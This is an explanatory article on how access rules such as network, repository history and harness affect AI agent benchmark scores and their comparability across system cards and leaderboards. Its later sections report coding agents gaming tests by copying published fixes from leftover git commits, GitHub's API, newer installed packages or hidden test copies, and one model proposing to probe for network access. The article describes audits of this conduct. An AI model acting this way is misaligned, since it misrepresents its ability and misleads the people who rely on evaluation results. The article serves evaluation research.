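# Internet access rules and the comparability of AI agent benchmark scores

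## What is an access condition, and why can it change a benchmark score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Developers publish the percentage of tasks a system gets right, and readers use those percentages to rank systems. In early language model benchmarks, the model received a question as text and answered in text, with no way to look anything up. Many current systems can run commands, search the web and open pages. If two such systems take the same benchmark under different rules about what they can access, a difference between their scores may come from the rules.

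An access condition is everything a system can reach during a test run beyond the model's own memory: web search, individual web pages, the network in general, the history of a code repository, and the software packages on the machine. A tester can usually control these separately, for example by closing the network but leaving the repository's history open, or by allowing searches but blocking certain sites.

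### One bug, from report to grade

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. Its function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, once crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable before giving it a value. A user reported the crash on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code and discuss changes, and the project later fixed the function. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this case as an example of a well-made benchmark task.

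A code repository holds a project's files and a record of their saved states, called commits. The task starts from the base commit, the state just before the real fix. The system under test receives the repository in that state and the text of the bug report, and must change the code to stop the crash. It does not see the tests used to grade its change. One test checks that kernS returns the right expression for the input in the report; it fails on the base commit and passes after a correct repair. Others passed before the repair and must still pass, which catches a change that fixes the crash but breaks something else.

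The system doing this work is an agent, a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and see their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that agents work over many turns and adapt to what they find. On the kernS task, the model might read the function, write an edit, run a small test of its own and edit again. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for what makes the agent run and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from, but benchmark papers often use the two words interchangeably.

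The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that is usually a software container. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, describes its sandbox in unusual detail on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It uses a bare Linux container and gives the model a command line and two tools for editing files. It allows no network access and deletes all repository history later than the original bug report. An agent working on the kernS bug therefore has only the old SymPy code, the packages that code needs, and what the model learned in training. If the network were opened or the history restored, the same model with the same instructions may be able to look up the existing fix instead of writing its own.

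Agents access the web through a search tool, which takes a query and returns a list of links, and a page-fetching tool, which opens one address and returns its text. In the simplest combination, described by Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, the model writes a query, the program opens the top result and extracts the visible text, and the model answers from that text. Some harnesses run their web tools outside the sandbox, so the tools still work when the sandbox is cut off from the network. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, therefore disabled the web tools separately when they locked their test environment.

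Changing the harness can also change a score, even when access stays the same. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models under three harnesses each, always with the same network lock. For two of the models, the best and worst harness scores were less than two points apart. For the third, Inkling, the difference was 7.5 points. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of access has to keep the harness the same.

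### Three kinds of benchmark

The kernS task belongs to the SWE-bench family. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Each model they evaluated received the issue and some files that a retrieval program had picked out, and wrote its edit from those. The models were not agents and could not look anything up. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

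Three later sets matter for comparing agents:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 of the original tasks. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the screening removed more than two thirds.
- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. Kabir, who developed it with the SWE-bench team, kept the original recipe, including the snapshot of the code from before the fix.
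- SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, report that the real fixes average 107 lines across four files, against 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. They published 731 tasks, kept 858 back to check for overfitting, and drew 276 from the private code of start-up companies.

Dan and colleagues have since revised the public part of Pro by repairing or discarding faulty tasks, which left 642. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of them when the network allows connections only to the model.

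*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions gathered from nearly a thousand subject experts and covering more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One, for example, asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. A question went to human reviewers only after several leading models had failed it. Questions also had to be "non-searchable", meaning that neither memory nor a simple lookup would be enough to answer them. The exam was therefore designed with access in mind from the start, but through rules about the questions rather than the conditions of the test.

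In BrowseComp, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2025, the system is instead supposed to search. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, explains that BrowseComp's writers started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. They then confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. Allabadi and colleagues quote a question whose answer is the name of a short-lived television series from the 1990s. The only clues are that one of its actors was born in Tennessee, another had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent more than thirty years in law enforcement.

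### Where an answer can come from

An agent can produce a correct repair of kernS in four ways. It may work out the repair by reading the function, noticing the variable without a value and supplying one. The model may have memorised the repair from its training data, since the repaired SymPy code is public, and could then reproduce the right lines without diagnosing the bug. The task environment may contain the repair, in commits made after the base commit or in a newer copy of SymPy among the installed packages. Or the agent may search the internet for the error message and open the page where the project posted its fix.

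An access rule governs the task environment and the outside network. It does not control reasoning or memorisation, which take place inside the model. Dan and colleagues list this among the limits of their locked protocol: the fixes in their tasks are older than the models, and closing the network does not remove them from training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included material from the SWE-bench tasks. The age of the tasks makes this more likely. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that half of the issues in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

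Even a closed-book run, in which the model has no search, browsing or other outside source, yields a mixture of reasoning and recall. The record of the run may not separate them, because a model that remembers the missing line and a model that works it out can type the same edit. Jimenez and colleagues looked for recall by comparing tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Most models did about equally well on both, which they took as a promising sign. The exception was GPT-4, which fell from 1.96% on the older tasks to zero on the newer ones. But the models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in either period, so there were few successes that recall could have explained.

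A closed-book run can still be useful. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 423 browsing questions in 13 languages, tested several models without internet access to check that its questions require finding evidence and can't be answered from recall. Open access doesn't always lead to copying, either. An agent might use the network to check in the Python manual how variables behave, then repair kernS itself.

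### Two agents, two orders

In this hypothetical example, agents A and B attempt the same 100 coding tasks, and each agent's results are the same on every run. Agent A solves 60 tasks unaided and never looks up a fix, even when the network is open. Agent B solves 50 unaided and, when the network is open, finds the published fix for 20 more.

| Invented example | Network closed | Network open | Access gap |
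|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent B | 50 | 70 | 20 |

A leads by ten points with the network closed, and B leads by ten with it open. The grading is correct in either case. All 70 of B's patches pass the tests, and so do all 60 of A's. The closed scores rank the agents by what they can do without finding a published fix, while the open scores rank them by how many of these particular bugs they can fix when other people's fixes are available. Someone choosing an agent for a company's private code, where nobody has published a fix, would care more about the closed-network ranking.

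Suppose next that each developer picks its own rule and publishes one score. Readers see 60 for Agent A against 70 for Agent B if B's developer tests with the network open, and 60 against 50 if it tests with the network closed. A's score is 60 either way, so readers can't tell from it which rule A's developer used. They also can't tell from B's 70 that 20 of those points came from lookups.

The last column gives the access gap, which is the score under open access minus the score under restricted access, with the same model, tasks and harness. The same rule produces a gap of zero for A and 20 for B, so open access does not add a fixed number of points. The gap also depends on the benchmark. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran the same commercial search agents with and without search. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose substantially when the agents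 could search, while scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, barely moved.

### Why solved public problems are the most exposed

Looking up an answer helps an agent only if the answer exists somewhere the agent can reach. Every SWE-bench task has a published solution, because a task enters the set only if a project has already accepted a fix and the tests that go with it. This requirement makes the benchmark cheap to build and possible to grade automatically. It also means that the published solution is certain to pass, since the grader uses that solution's own tests.

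The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were supposed to have no easily found answers when experts wrote them. Most of their exposure therefore comes after publication, when copies of the questions and answers can appear in search results. BrowseComp's answers, by contrast, have to be on the web, but the difficulty is in assembling the clues, and a page that merely contains an answer doesn't identify it as the answer to the question.

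Benchmark designers have tried several defences, most of which work only against memorisation. Deng and colleagues built the public and held-back parts of SWE-Bench Pro from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute altered versions of the code to share them on the same terms. They reasoned that AI companies would be wary of training on such code. Even if companies avoid it, an agent with network access can read this public code during the test. Keeping the 858 tasks private has the same weakness, because it hides the task descriptions but leaves the fixes in open-source projects. Jimenez and colleagues proposed collecting new issues from after a model's training date. This doesn't prevent lookup either, since a fix that a project accepted last month is already on GitHub when the test runs.

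Agents cannot recall or look up solutions in private code, at least while it stays private. In tests by Deng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the tasks from start-ups' private code, while GPT-5 resolved 41.8% and 15.7%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of commercial codebases. Scores would also drop if some of the public results relied on recall or lookup. Because the two sets contain different tasks, we cannot tell from this comparison how much each cause contributed.

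## How do results from different access conditions end up in the same table?

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. System cards often include a table of benchmark scores for the new model and its rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, has such a table, and one of its rows covers SWE-bench Pro:

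| Model | Score on SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 |

Anthropic tested the Claude models itself, but it did not produce the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Anthropic explains under the table that competitors' figures come from their developers' system cards or from benchmark leaderboards. A reader would need the access rules behind both scores to know how much of Fable 5.1's 16.6-point lead comes from the model.

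In Anthropic's own tests, the Claude models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and each score is an average over five trials. But the card's entry for SWE-bench Pro contains only a short description of the tasks and the score. Anthropic does not state there whether the agent could use the network, whether the repositories still held future commits, or which harness ran the model. It is more specific about other benchmarks in the card. For Humanity's Last Exam, it lists the web tools and the sites it blocked. For ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, it does not allow internet access.

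The earlier cards also don't specify what an agent could open during a run. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", the ground truth being each project's real fix. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "no" to "reduced", which is more accurate because the fixes for Pro's public tasks are in open-source repositories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, keeps "reduced", and the September card drops the phrase. In May and June, Anthropic also referred readers to its screening for memorised answers, but memorisation is a separate issue from looking answers up during a run.

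### Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro

Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is 69.2%. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives two more scores for the same model, from tests at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

| Tester | What the agent could reach | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | 69.2 |
| Cursor, ordinary harness | Public web and repository history | 87.1 |
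| Cursor, restricted harness | Package registries only, with the history removed | 73.0 |

If a reader knew only the 87.1 score for Opus 4.8 and added it to Anthropic's September table, Opus 4.8 would appear to lead Fable 5.1, released three months later, by about six points. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 trails Fable 5.1 by twelve points.

Cursor set out to change internet access between its two scores, which are 14.1 points apart. Comparing either score with Anthropic's is harder because several other conditions may differ.

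Reasoning effort probably explains little of the difference. Both companies used the maximum setting, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did about as well on Pro at the next setting down. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. Anthropic averaged five trials, and even a single run of Pro's 731 public tasks has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points at a 73% success rate.

The harness is a more likely cause. Anthropic does not name the harness it used for Pro. Dan and colleagues found a harness effect of 7.5 points for Inkling, and an effect that large would more than account for the 3.8 points between 69.2 and 73.0. The harness also includes the instructions to the model, which can affect how often the model looks for an existing fix. Jain found that the model did this more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

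Anthropic does not give the number or version of its Pro tasks, so the companies may not have used exactly the same ones. Differences in tasks can affect scores more than internet access does. Anthropic reports 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 on Pro, about twenty points below the 99.4% the same model scored on Dan and colleagues' revised tasks with the network locked.

Access conditions may also differ because testers use different versions of the environment image, a saved copy of the sandbox with the repository and its packages already in place. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed future commits from their images and cleaned them up further in early 2026, but Jain notes that Cursor had copied its images before the first of these changes. A tester who downloaded the images later could therefore run a benchmark of the same name with less commit history in it, without having chosen a stricter rule.

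For these reasons, the 69.2 is only limited evidence about Anthropic's own access rule. The score is lower than Cursor's score with restricted access, which would be surprising if Anthropic's agent had found published fixes as often as Cursor's did in the ordinary harness. Anthropic may have restricted access without mentioning it in the SWE-bench section, or it may have left the network open and used a harness in which the model seldom looked for fixes. In either case, if Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in the same way, lookups by that model probably account for only a small part of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is an inference from another company's experiment with an older model, and it doesn't show how the 64.6 was obtained.

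### Why copied scores are hard to compare

A developer that copies a rival's published score saves the cost of running the rival's model but cannot apply its own rules to that score. In the May card, Anthropic revised the BrowseComp score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, partly because it had adopted a new blocklist, a list of addresses the agent may not reach. The same row contains scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that came from outside Anthropic. Anthropic could retest its own model under the new blocklist, but it would have had to run the other two models to update their scores.

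A developer's own scores can also change from card to card for reasons unrelated to looking up answers. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line. Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on it in the May card and 82.7% in the June card, both times at high reasoning effort. Between the two cards, Anthropic changed the harness and the cloud setup. Anthropic reports that the old harness ran out of time 2.7 times as often as the new one at one of the effort settings. GPT-5.5's entry also rose, from 78.2% to 83.4%, and the second figure came from a run in OpenAI's own Codex harness. The reported changes in harness and infrastructure could account for all 8.1 points of Opus 4.8's increase, though a reader who saw only the two scores might suspect looser internet restrictions.

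The alternative is to run the rival model, as Anthropic did on FrontierBench, a set of 74 harder command-line tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness and on the same cloud setup as its own models, "to keep the comparison fair". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4%. This removes the most obvious differences in setup, though each model still ran at the effort setting that suited it best. But copying scores remains common. On its product page for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic compares its own Terminal-Bench 4.0 results with figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol "as reported by OpenAI".

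Some mixed comparisons are labelled. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has a bar chart of scores on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. It shows the Claude models with and without tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash only without tools, because the company that made the test ran them that way. The tools are a sandbox and an image-cropping program, and they raise Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2% without needing the web. Readers can compare the bars without tools, but anyone who compares each company's tallest bar will be comparing a model that can measure and enlarge the image with models that can only look at it.

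### Leaderboards that collect scores from many developers

A leaderboard that takes its scores from many reports has the same problem as a system card, but with more sources to reconcile. Two leaderboards for search benchmarks disclose this problem more openly than most.

Zoom, the video-call company, also builds AI agents and maintains the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. It gives three reasons for starting another board for this exam. The official board and many others focus on models without tools. Other boards often mix scores on all 2,500 questions with scores on the 2,158 that contain only text. Search engines have also indexed copies of the exam, so an agent that does not filter its search results may score higher by finding them.

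Zoom solves the second problem by keeping two separate tables. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, for example, scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only questions. If a board listed the higher figure beside other systems' full-set scores, Grok 4 Heavy would gain more than six points without any change in access.

Zoom adds a filtering badge to an entry if the developer mentions any filtering for that agent or an earlier version of it. In the July 2026 edition, 29 of the 39 entries in the full-set table have the badge. Zoom warns that an agent without one may still have used filtering, and that an agent with one may have blocked too little. Blocking only Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, would not be enough. A system from the company Poetiq, which has no badge, scored 55.0%, just above Claude Opus 4.7, which has a badge and scored 54.7%. Zoom takes every score from the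 developer's own report, so it cannot tell whether Poetiq would keep that lead if both used the same filter.

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* ranks 82 entries from research papers, company announcements and product pages. They include models without browsing, models with search tools, complete research products and groups of agents working together. Steel.dev advises readers to compare entries only when their tool access, handling of long transcripts and number of attempts match, but it puts them all in one numbered list. OpenAI's o1, tested without browsing, scored 9.9% and ranks just above a search agent built on DeepSeek-R1 (8.9%). It also ranks above GPT-4o with browsing (1.9%).

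The word "browsing" also covers several access conditions. GPT-5.4 has more than one entry on the board. OpenAI's own score for it is 82.7%. Parallel, a company that sells search services for AI agents, ran the same model in a harness that allowed up to 25 searches and page fetches, and changed only the search provider. GPT-5.4 scored 53% and 51% with two versions of Parallel's search, 42% with Tavily and 40% with Exa. Parallel has a commercial interest in that ordering, but the results suggest that two agents with permission to search the whole web may in practice reach different parts of it.

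The entries also differ in ways that have little to do with what the agent can reach. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scores 67.5% when its harness manages the growing transcript of a long search and 52.0% when it does not. Claude Opus 4.8 is in eighth place with 84.3% as a single agent, but the 88.5% it scores as a group of agents would put it third. Several of Parallel's entries use a fixed sample of 100 questions instead of all 1,266. At a score of 58%, the standard error for 100 questions is about five points, enough to move an entry past several of its neighbours.

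Steel.dev adds a note to each entry, and its detail varies with the original report. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note lists search, Python and browsing. For GPT-5.2 Pro, it gives only the model's name and OpenAI as the source of the score. For Claude Opus 4.7, Steel.dev lists the 79.3% that Anthropic first announced, which was obtained under an earlier set of rules. Anthropic's May card gives 79.8% after the change of blocklist and other settings.

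Complete research products raise a further problem because search is part of what the customer buys. An outside tester can evaluate such a product as sold but may be unable to run it closed-book or give it the same blocklist as a competitor. Han and colleagues could switch search off in the commercial agents they tested, but where a tester cannot change the setting, the maker determines the access condition and can change it after the test.

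### Access rules in coding benchmarks

The original SWE-bench had little need for an access rule, because the models that Jimenez and colleagues first tested on it had no tools. Developers later ran agents on it, each in a harness of their own choosing, and the harness determined whether the agent could use the network. The SWE-bench leaderboard accepted many kinds of system.

The SWE-bench maintainers later added the Bash Only board, which removes much of this variety by giving every model the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. They use one configuration for all models and number its versions so that readers can see when the setup has changed. Their description from October 2025 does not mention the network or the repository history. With a command line, a model can download web pages if the sandbox has a connection, and can read future commits if they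 are still in the repository. The shared harness should make scores on the board more comparable with one another, as long as every model also gets the same sandbox. Readers still cannot tell from it whether those scores are comparable with Epoch AI's scores for the same 500 tasks.

SWE-rebench, a benchmark that continually collects new GitHub issues, also leaves internet access partly unspecified. Its developers argue that SWE-bench results are hard to compare because each team uses its own harness, instructions and retry rules. They run every model themselves, five times, with identical instructions and a fixed limit on transcript length. They also mark results on issues that are older than the model, which helps readers spot possible memorisation. They tell the agent it can install missing packages with standard tools such as pip, which normally requires a connection to at least a package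 registry, but they do not explain what else the agent can reach.

The written rules differ widely, even among tests that use the same kind of task:

| Test | Network during the run | Later repository history |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Closed | Deleted |
| Cursor's restricted harness | Package registries only | Deleted |
| SWE-bench, Bash Only | Not stated | Not stated |
| SWE-rebench | Not stated; package installation allowed | Not stated |
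| Anthropic, SWE-bench Pro | Not stated | Not stated |
| ProgramBench | No internet | The agent gets no repository |

A tester can set its own rule when the benchmark does not set one, as Epoch AI did. It built its images from an older release of SWE-bench, version 2.1.0, and deletes the later history each time it starts a container, so its restriction does not depend on whether the maintainers had already cleaned those images.

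As part of the task, ProgramBench bans internet access and tools that turn compiled code back into source code. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs include well-known open-source projects such as SQLite and FFmpeg, so an agent with an internet connection could download the code. Anthropic repeats the ban on internet access in its cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic discusses time limits, memory, processors and the choice of sandbox provider in the September card but gives no network rule.

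Scores can differ even under the same access rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 scored 83% on ProgramBench after one working session and 93% after five. The September card lists 85.4% for the same model, using the benchmark's usual harness without its six-hour time limit. The internet was off limits in all of these runs, so the differences must come from something else, such as the number of sessions or the harness.

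Some testers restrict access through instructions to the model. Endor Labs, a software security company with its own leaderboard for coding agents, forbids agents to inspect the repository's history. After testing Claude Fable 5, it reported signs of cheating on 38 tasks and attributed 33 of them to memorisation. This ban works only if the model obeys it, whereas Epoch AI's agents have no later history to read. Both testers could describe their rule as "no use of git history", which would hide the difference in their access conditions.

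A rule that exists only as a harness default matters more when agents check what they can access. Snorkel AI (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 working on a task from Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark. The model wrote that the task seemed to match a real change in Immich, a photo-management project, and proposed checking for network access so it could look at the actual code. An agent in such a run can do that only if someone left the connection open. Snorkel AI adds that ProgramBench's developers found reward hacking, in which agents score points in ways the test was not meant to reward, even with the internet blocked.

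Another safeguard is to inspect the answers afterwards. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script, written by one of the benchmark's developers, that compares submitted patches with the projects' real fixes. The script first removes comments and other incidental differences, and the developer treated a submission as suspicious if a high percentage of its patches then matched exactly. This can reveal wholesale copying on a leaderboard that accepts results from many harnesses. However, an exact match does not show whether the agent looked up the fix, remembered it or arrived at the same short edit independently. The script also misses fixes that an agent found and rewrote.

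## How can a coding agent find the published fix during a test?

An agent can find an existing fix in two main places. In history mining, it finds the fix in future commits (versions of the code saved after the base commit) that the tester has left in the repository. In upstream lookup, it finds the fix on the public web or on a code host such as GitHub. History mining needs no network access, and upstream lookup still works if the tester deletes the history.

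### Later commits left in the repository

Most open-source projects record their changes with a program called git. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that each commit holds a snapshot of all the project's files, a message, and the identifiers of the commits that came directly before it. These links run only backwards, so the commit before the kernS repair contains no link to the repair. Git keeps track of the newest work with references, such as branches and tags, which are names that point to a commit.

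To build a coding task, a tester usually copies the project's whole repository and then resets it to the base commit. The reset moves a pointer and restores the old files, but it doesn't delete the later commits. The agent sees only older commits if it lists the history from its current position, but listing the history of every branch also shows the later ones, including the fix.

Deleting the branches and tags does not solve the problem either. The later commits become "unreachable", meaning that no reference leads to them, but git normally keeps them for a grace period. It keeps them longer if they still appear in its log of where each reference used to point. An agent can use git to list these commits and then open them.

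| What the tester does | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|
| Resets to the base commit | Later commits, through other branches and tags |
| Also deletes later branches and tags | Later commits, by searching git's storage |
| Also clears the reference log and discards unreachable commits | History up to the base commit |
| Replaces the history with one new commit | The current files only |

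The agent still has to pick out the right commit, often from thousands. Commit messages usually describe the change, so the agent can look for one that matches the bug report. Git can then show which lines changed. In one run that Jain describes, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 found the commit with the fix, read the changes and used git to apply them to its own copy of the code.

An agent can find a fix in the repository's history even if the fix was never public. Superconductor, which sells tools for working with coding agents, tests agents on changes that its own engineers have already made to its product. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that the company noticed one agent's solution looked suspiciously like the original. The agent had found the finished feature on the project's main branch and copied the commit.

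### The fix on the public web

The issue behind a SWE-bench task, its discussion and the merged fix are public on GitHub. The pull request with the fix usually also contains the tests that grade the agent's work.

An agent can also skip the web pages and request the data directly. On a task from Apache Druid, a database project, Claude Opus 4.8 asked GitHub for the list of files that the merged pull request had changed. The reply to such a request also contains the changes. Another agent in Jain's audit found a copy of the SWE-bench data online that included the hidden tests and the real fix.

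Less commonly, an agent can find the fix by installing a newer version of the package. If it uses pip to install the latest SymPy, it can open the installed files and read the repaired kernS. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw OpenAI's o3 read newer library code this way. CAISI had allowed internet access because agents needed to install dependencies. Cursor's restricted harness also allows access to package registries, so an agent could in principle do the same there.

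Sometimes an agent can tell from the test environment that a fix exists. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The tester's image contained a newer copy of jq that already included the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug with it. The agent inferred that the bug had been fixed and began searching for the solution.

### The leaks and repairs of 2025 and 2026

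In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents taking SWE-bench Verified could see future commits, and that some had used them. The SWE-bench team had written code to hide later history and had believed it was enough. On the discussion site Hacker News, team members said they had missed the problem because only recent models seemed to exploit it, and that they were already rolling out repaired containers.

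One team member wrote that the bug had affected "a tiny fraction of existing agents in a tiny fraction of their runs". Another user objected that the team had described its check as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to examine existing runs. The objection was fair, though the user thought the estimate was probably right.

The team repaired its images in 2025 and again in early 2026. However, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports, from an inspection of its containers, that at least one version of the team's image-building code cleaned only the Python repositories. For other languages, the code removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. SWE-bench Multilingual contains no Python tasks, so none of its histories were cleaned. Agents could search the history for a pull request number from the task description and find the commit with the fix.

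Developers were also moving to SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended Pro instead, because scores on Verified increasingly reflected what models had seen in training. But Pro's public containers had the same history leak. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit separate from CAISI, found it while preparing its own leaderboard. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup only reset each repository to the base commit. Connor Adams reported the leak on Pro's GitHub page, and in May Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit of agents that had used the leak.

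CAIS made its own repair by moving the original history to a hidden folder, giving the agent a new repository with a single commit, and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warned that the official Pro images in Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, might remain unpatched, and that stronger models might get around these measures. The original history is still on the disk during the run, so an agent that searches every folder might find it.

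Repairing an official image does not change the copies that testers such as Cursor have already downloaded. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) ran its main SWE-bench Pro tests on the public containers as released, with future commits still in them, and repeated them for many of the models on cleaned copies. A 2026 score labelled "SWE-bench Pro" could therefore come from an agent with the fix in its repository, an agent with no later history, or an agent with neither later history nor access to GitHub.

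### How often agents found the fix

In November 2025, CAISI published one of the first counts of agents looking up fixes. It built a tool that used a language model to search its old test logs, and people then checked each successful case. The SWE-bench Verified logs covered 2,490 runs, with five models each attempting 498 tasks once. In two of these runs, both by o3, the agent solved the task by looking up newer code. Hamin and Edelman give the resulting rate of 0.1% as a lower bound. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 open some future commits, but never the one with the fix it needed.

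Later audits found much higher rates:

| Audit | Agents and tasks | What it counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five models, SWE-bench Verified | Solved by reading newer code | At least 0.1% |
| Datacurve | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, SWE-bench Pro | Took the fix from repository history | Over 12% for each model |
| Gupta and colleagues | 13 models, SWE-bench Pro | Solved after displaying the exact commit with the fix | 0 to 5.33%, depending on the model |
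| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Found the fix on the web | 57% |
| Jain | Same runs | Found the fix in repository history | 9% |
| Rajendhran | 38 agent configurations, Superconductor's code | Retrieved the original solution and used it | 14% |

The Datacurve figures come from VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Jain's audit used a model to read 731 runs with the pass/fail results hidden, and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. When both routes were open, Opus 4.8 used the web about six times as often as the repository's history, so cleaning that history alone would have left most of the lookups possible.

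The early counts were so low probably mainly because of the models tested. Of the five that CAISI examined, only o3 ever succeeded by looking up newer code, and its rate of 0.4% is higher than the average over all five. The audits from 2026 mostly tested newer models, which may search more often or more skilfully. The tasks may have mattered too. SWE-bench Verified has shorter and older tasks than SWE-bench Pro, and an agent that can fix a bug quickly has less reason to search.

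The counting rules also lowered the counts. CAISI counted only successful lookups and acknowledged that its tool might have missed some. It found that failed attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. Gupta and colleagues used an even narrower rule and explain why their count is also a lower bound. They counted a run only if the agent solved the task and had used one particular git command to display the exact commit with the fix. This rule misses agents that read the same lines in a general listing of changes, a later release, or a neighbouring commit with the same edit.

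Gupta and colleagues found a rate of 4.67% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Datacurve found one above 12%. The narrow rule probably explains part of the difference. The audits also disagree about which models find the published fix. VentureBeat reported that most models ignored the history but Claude did not. Among Gupta and colleagues' 13 models, however, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 5.33%, and six models, including an older Claude model, had no confirmed cases.

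Instructions may account for some of these differences. Gupta and colleagues tested four Qwen models with their usual prompt, with and without an added instruction to inspect the git history before editing. For Qwen3.6 27B, the instruction raised the estimated share of runs solved with leaked history from 2.6% to 23.1%. Qwen3-Coder Next was already at 18.1% without it. A harness that encourages agents to study a project's history, which is ordinary advice for a programmer, can therefore increase copying even if its instructions don't mention copying.

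### Agents that search when there is nothing to find

An agent can't retrieve the fix when both routes are closed, but it may still spend part of the run looking for it. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing future commits. Depending on the model, between 60.7% and 90.1% of runs contained at least one attempted shortcut with the network open, and between 58.7% and 91.0% did with it closed. The paper counts writing code from memory as a shortcut, so these figures do not measure searching alone.

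Gui's study looks only at what agents tried to find and leaves out memorised fixes. It covers nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, and recent models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Each attempted 20 tasks three times, for 540 runs in total. The tasks came from three very large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg, and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers. Gui blocked the network and removed future and unreachable commits. The agents could read files but not change them, and had to write a repair plan.

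Gui sorted the searches by how far they went beyond normal engineering work. The mildest were looking for later commits on other branches and trying to contact the original project online. Searching git's internal storage for commits that no branch led to was more serious, and searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests was the most serious. Gui did not count listing the full history with a routine command, since programmers do this all the time.

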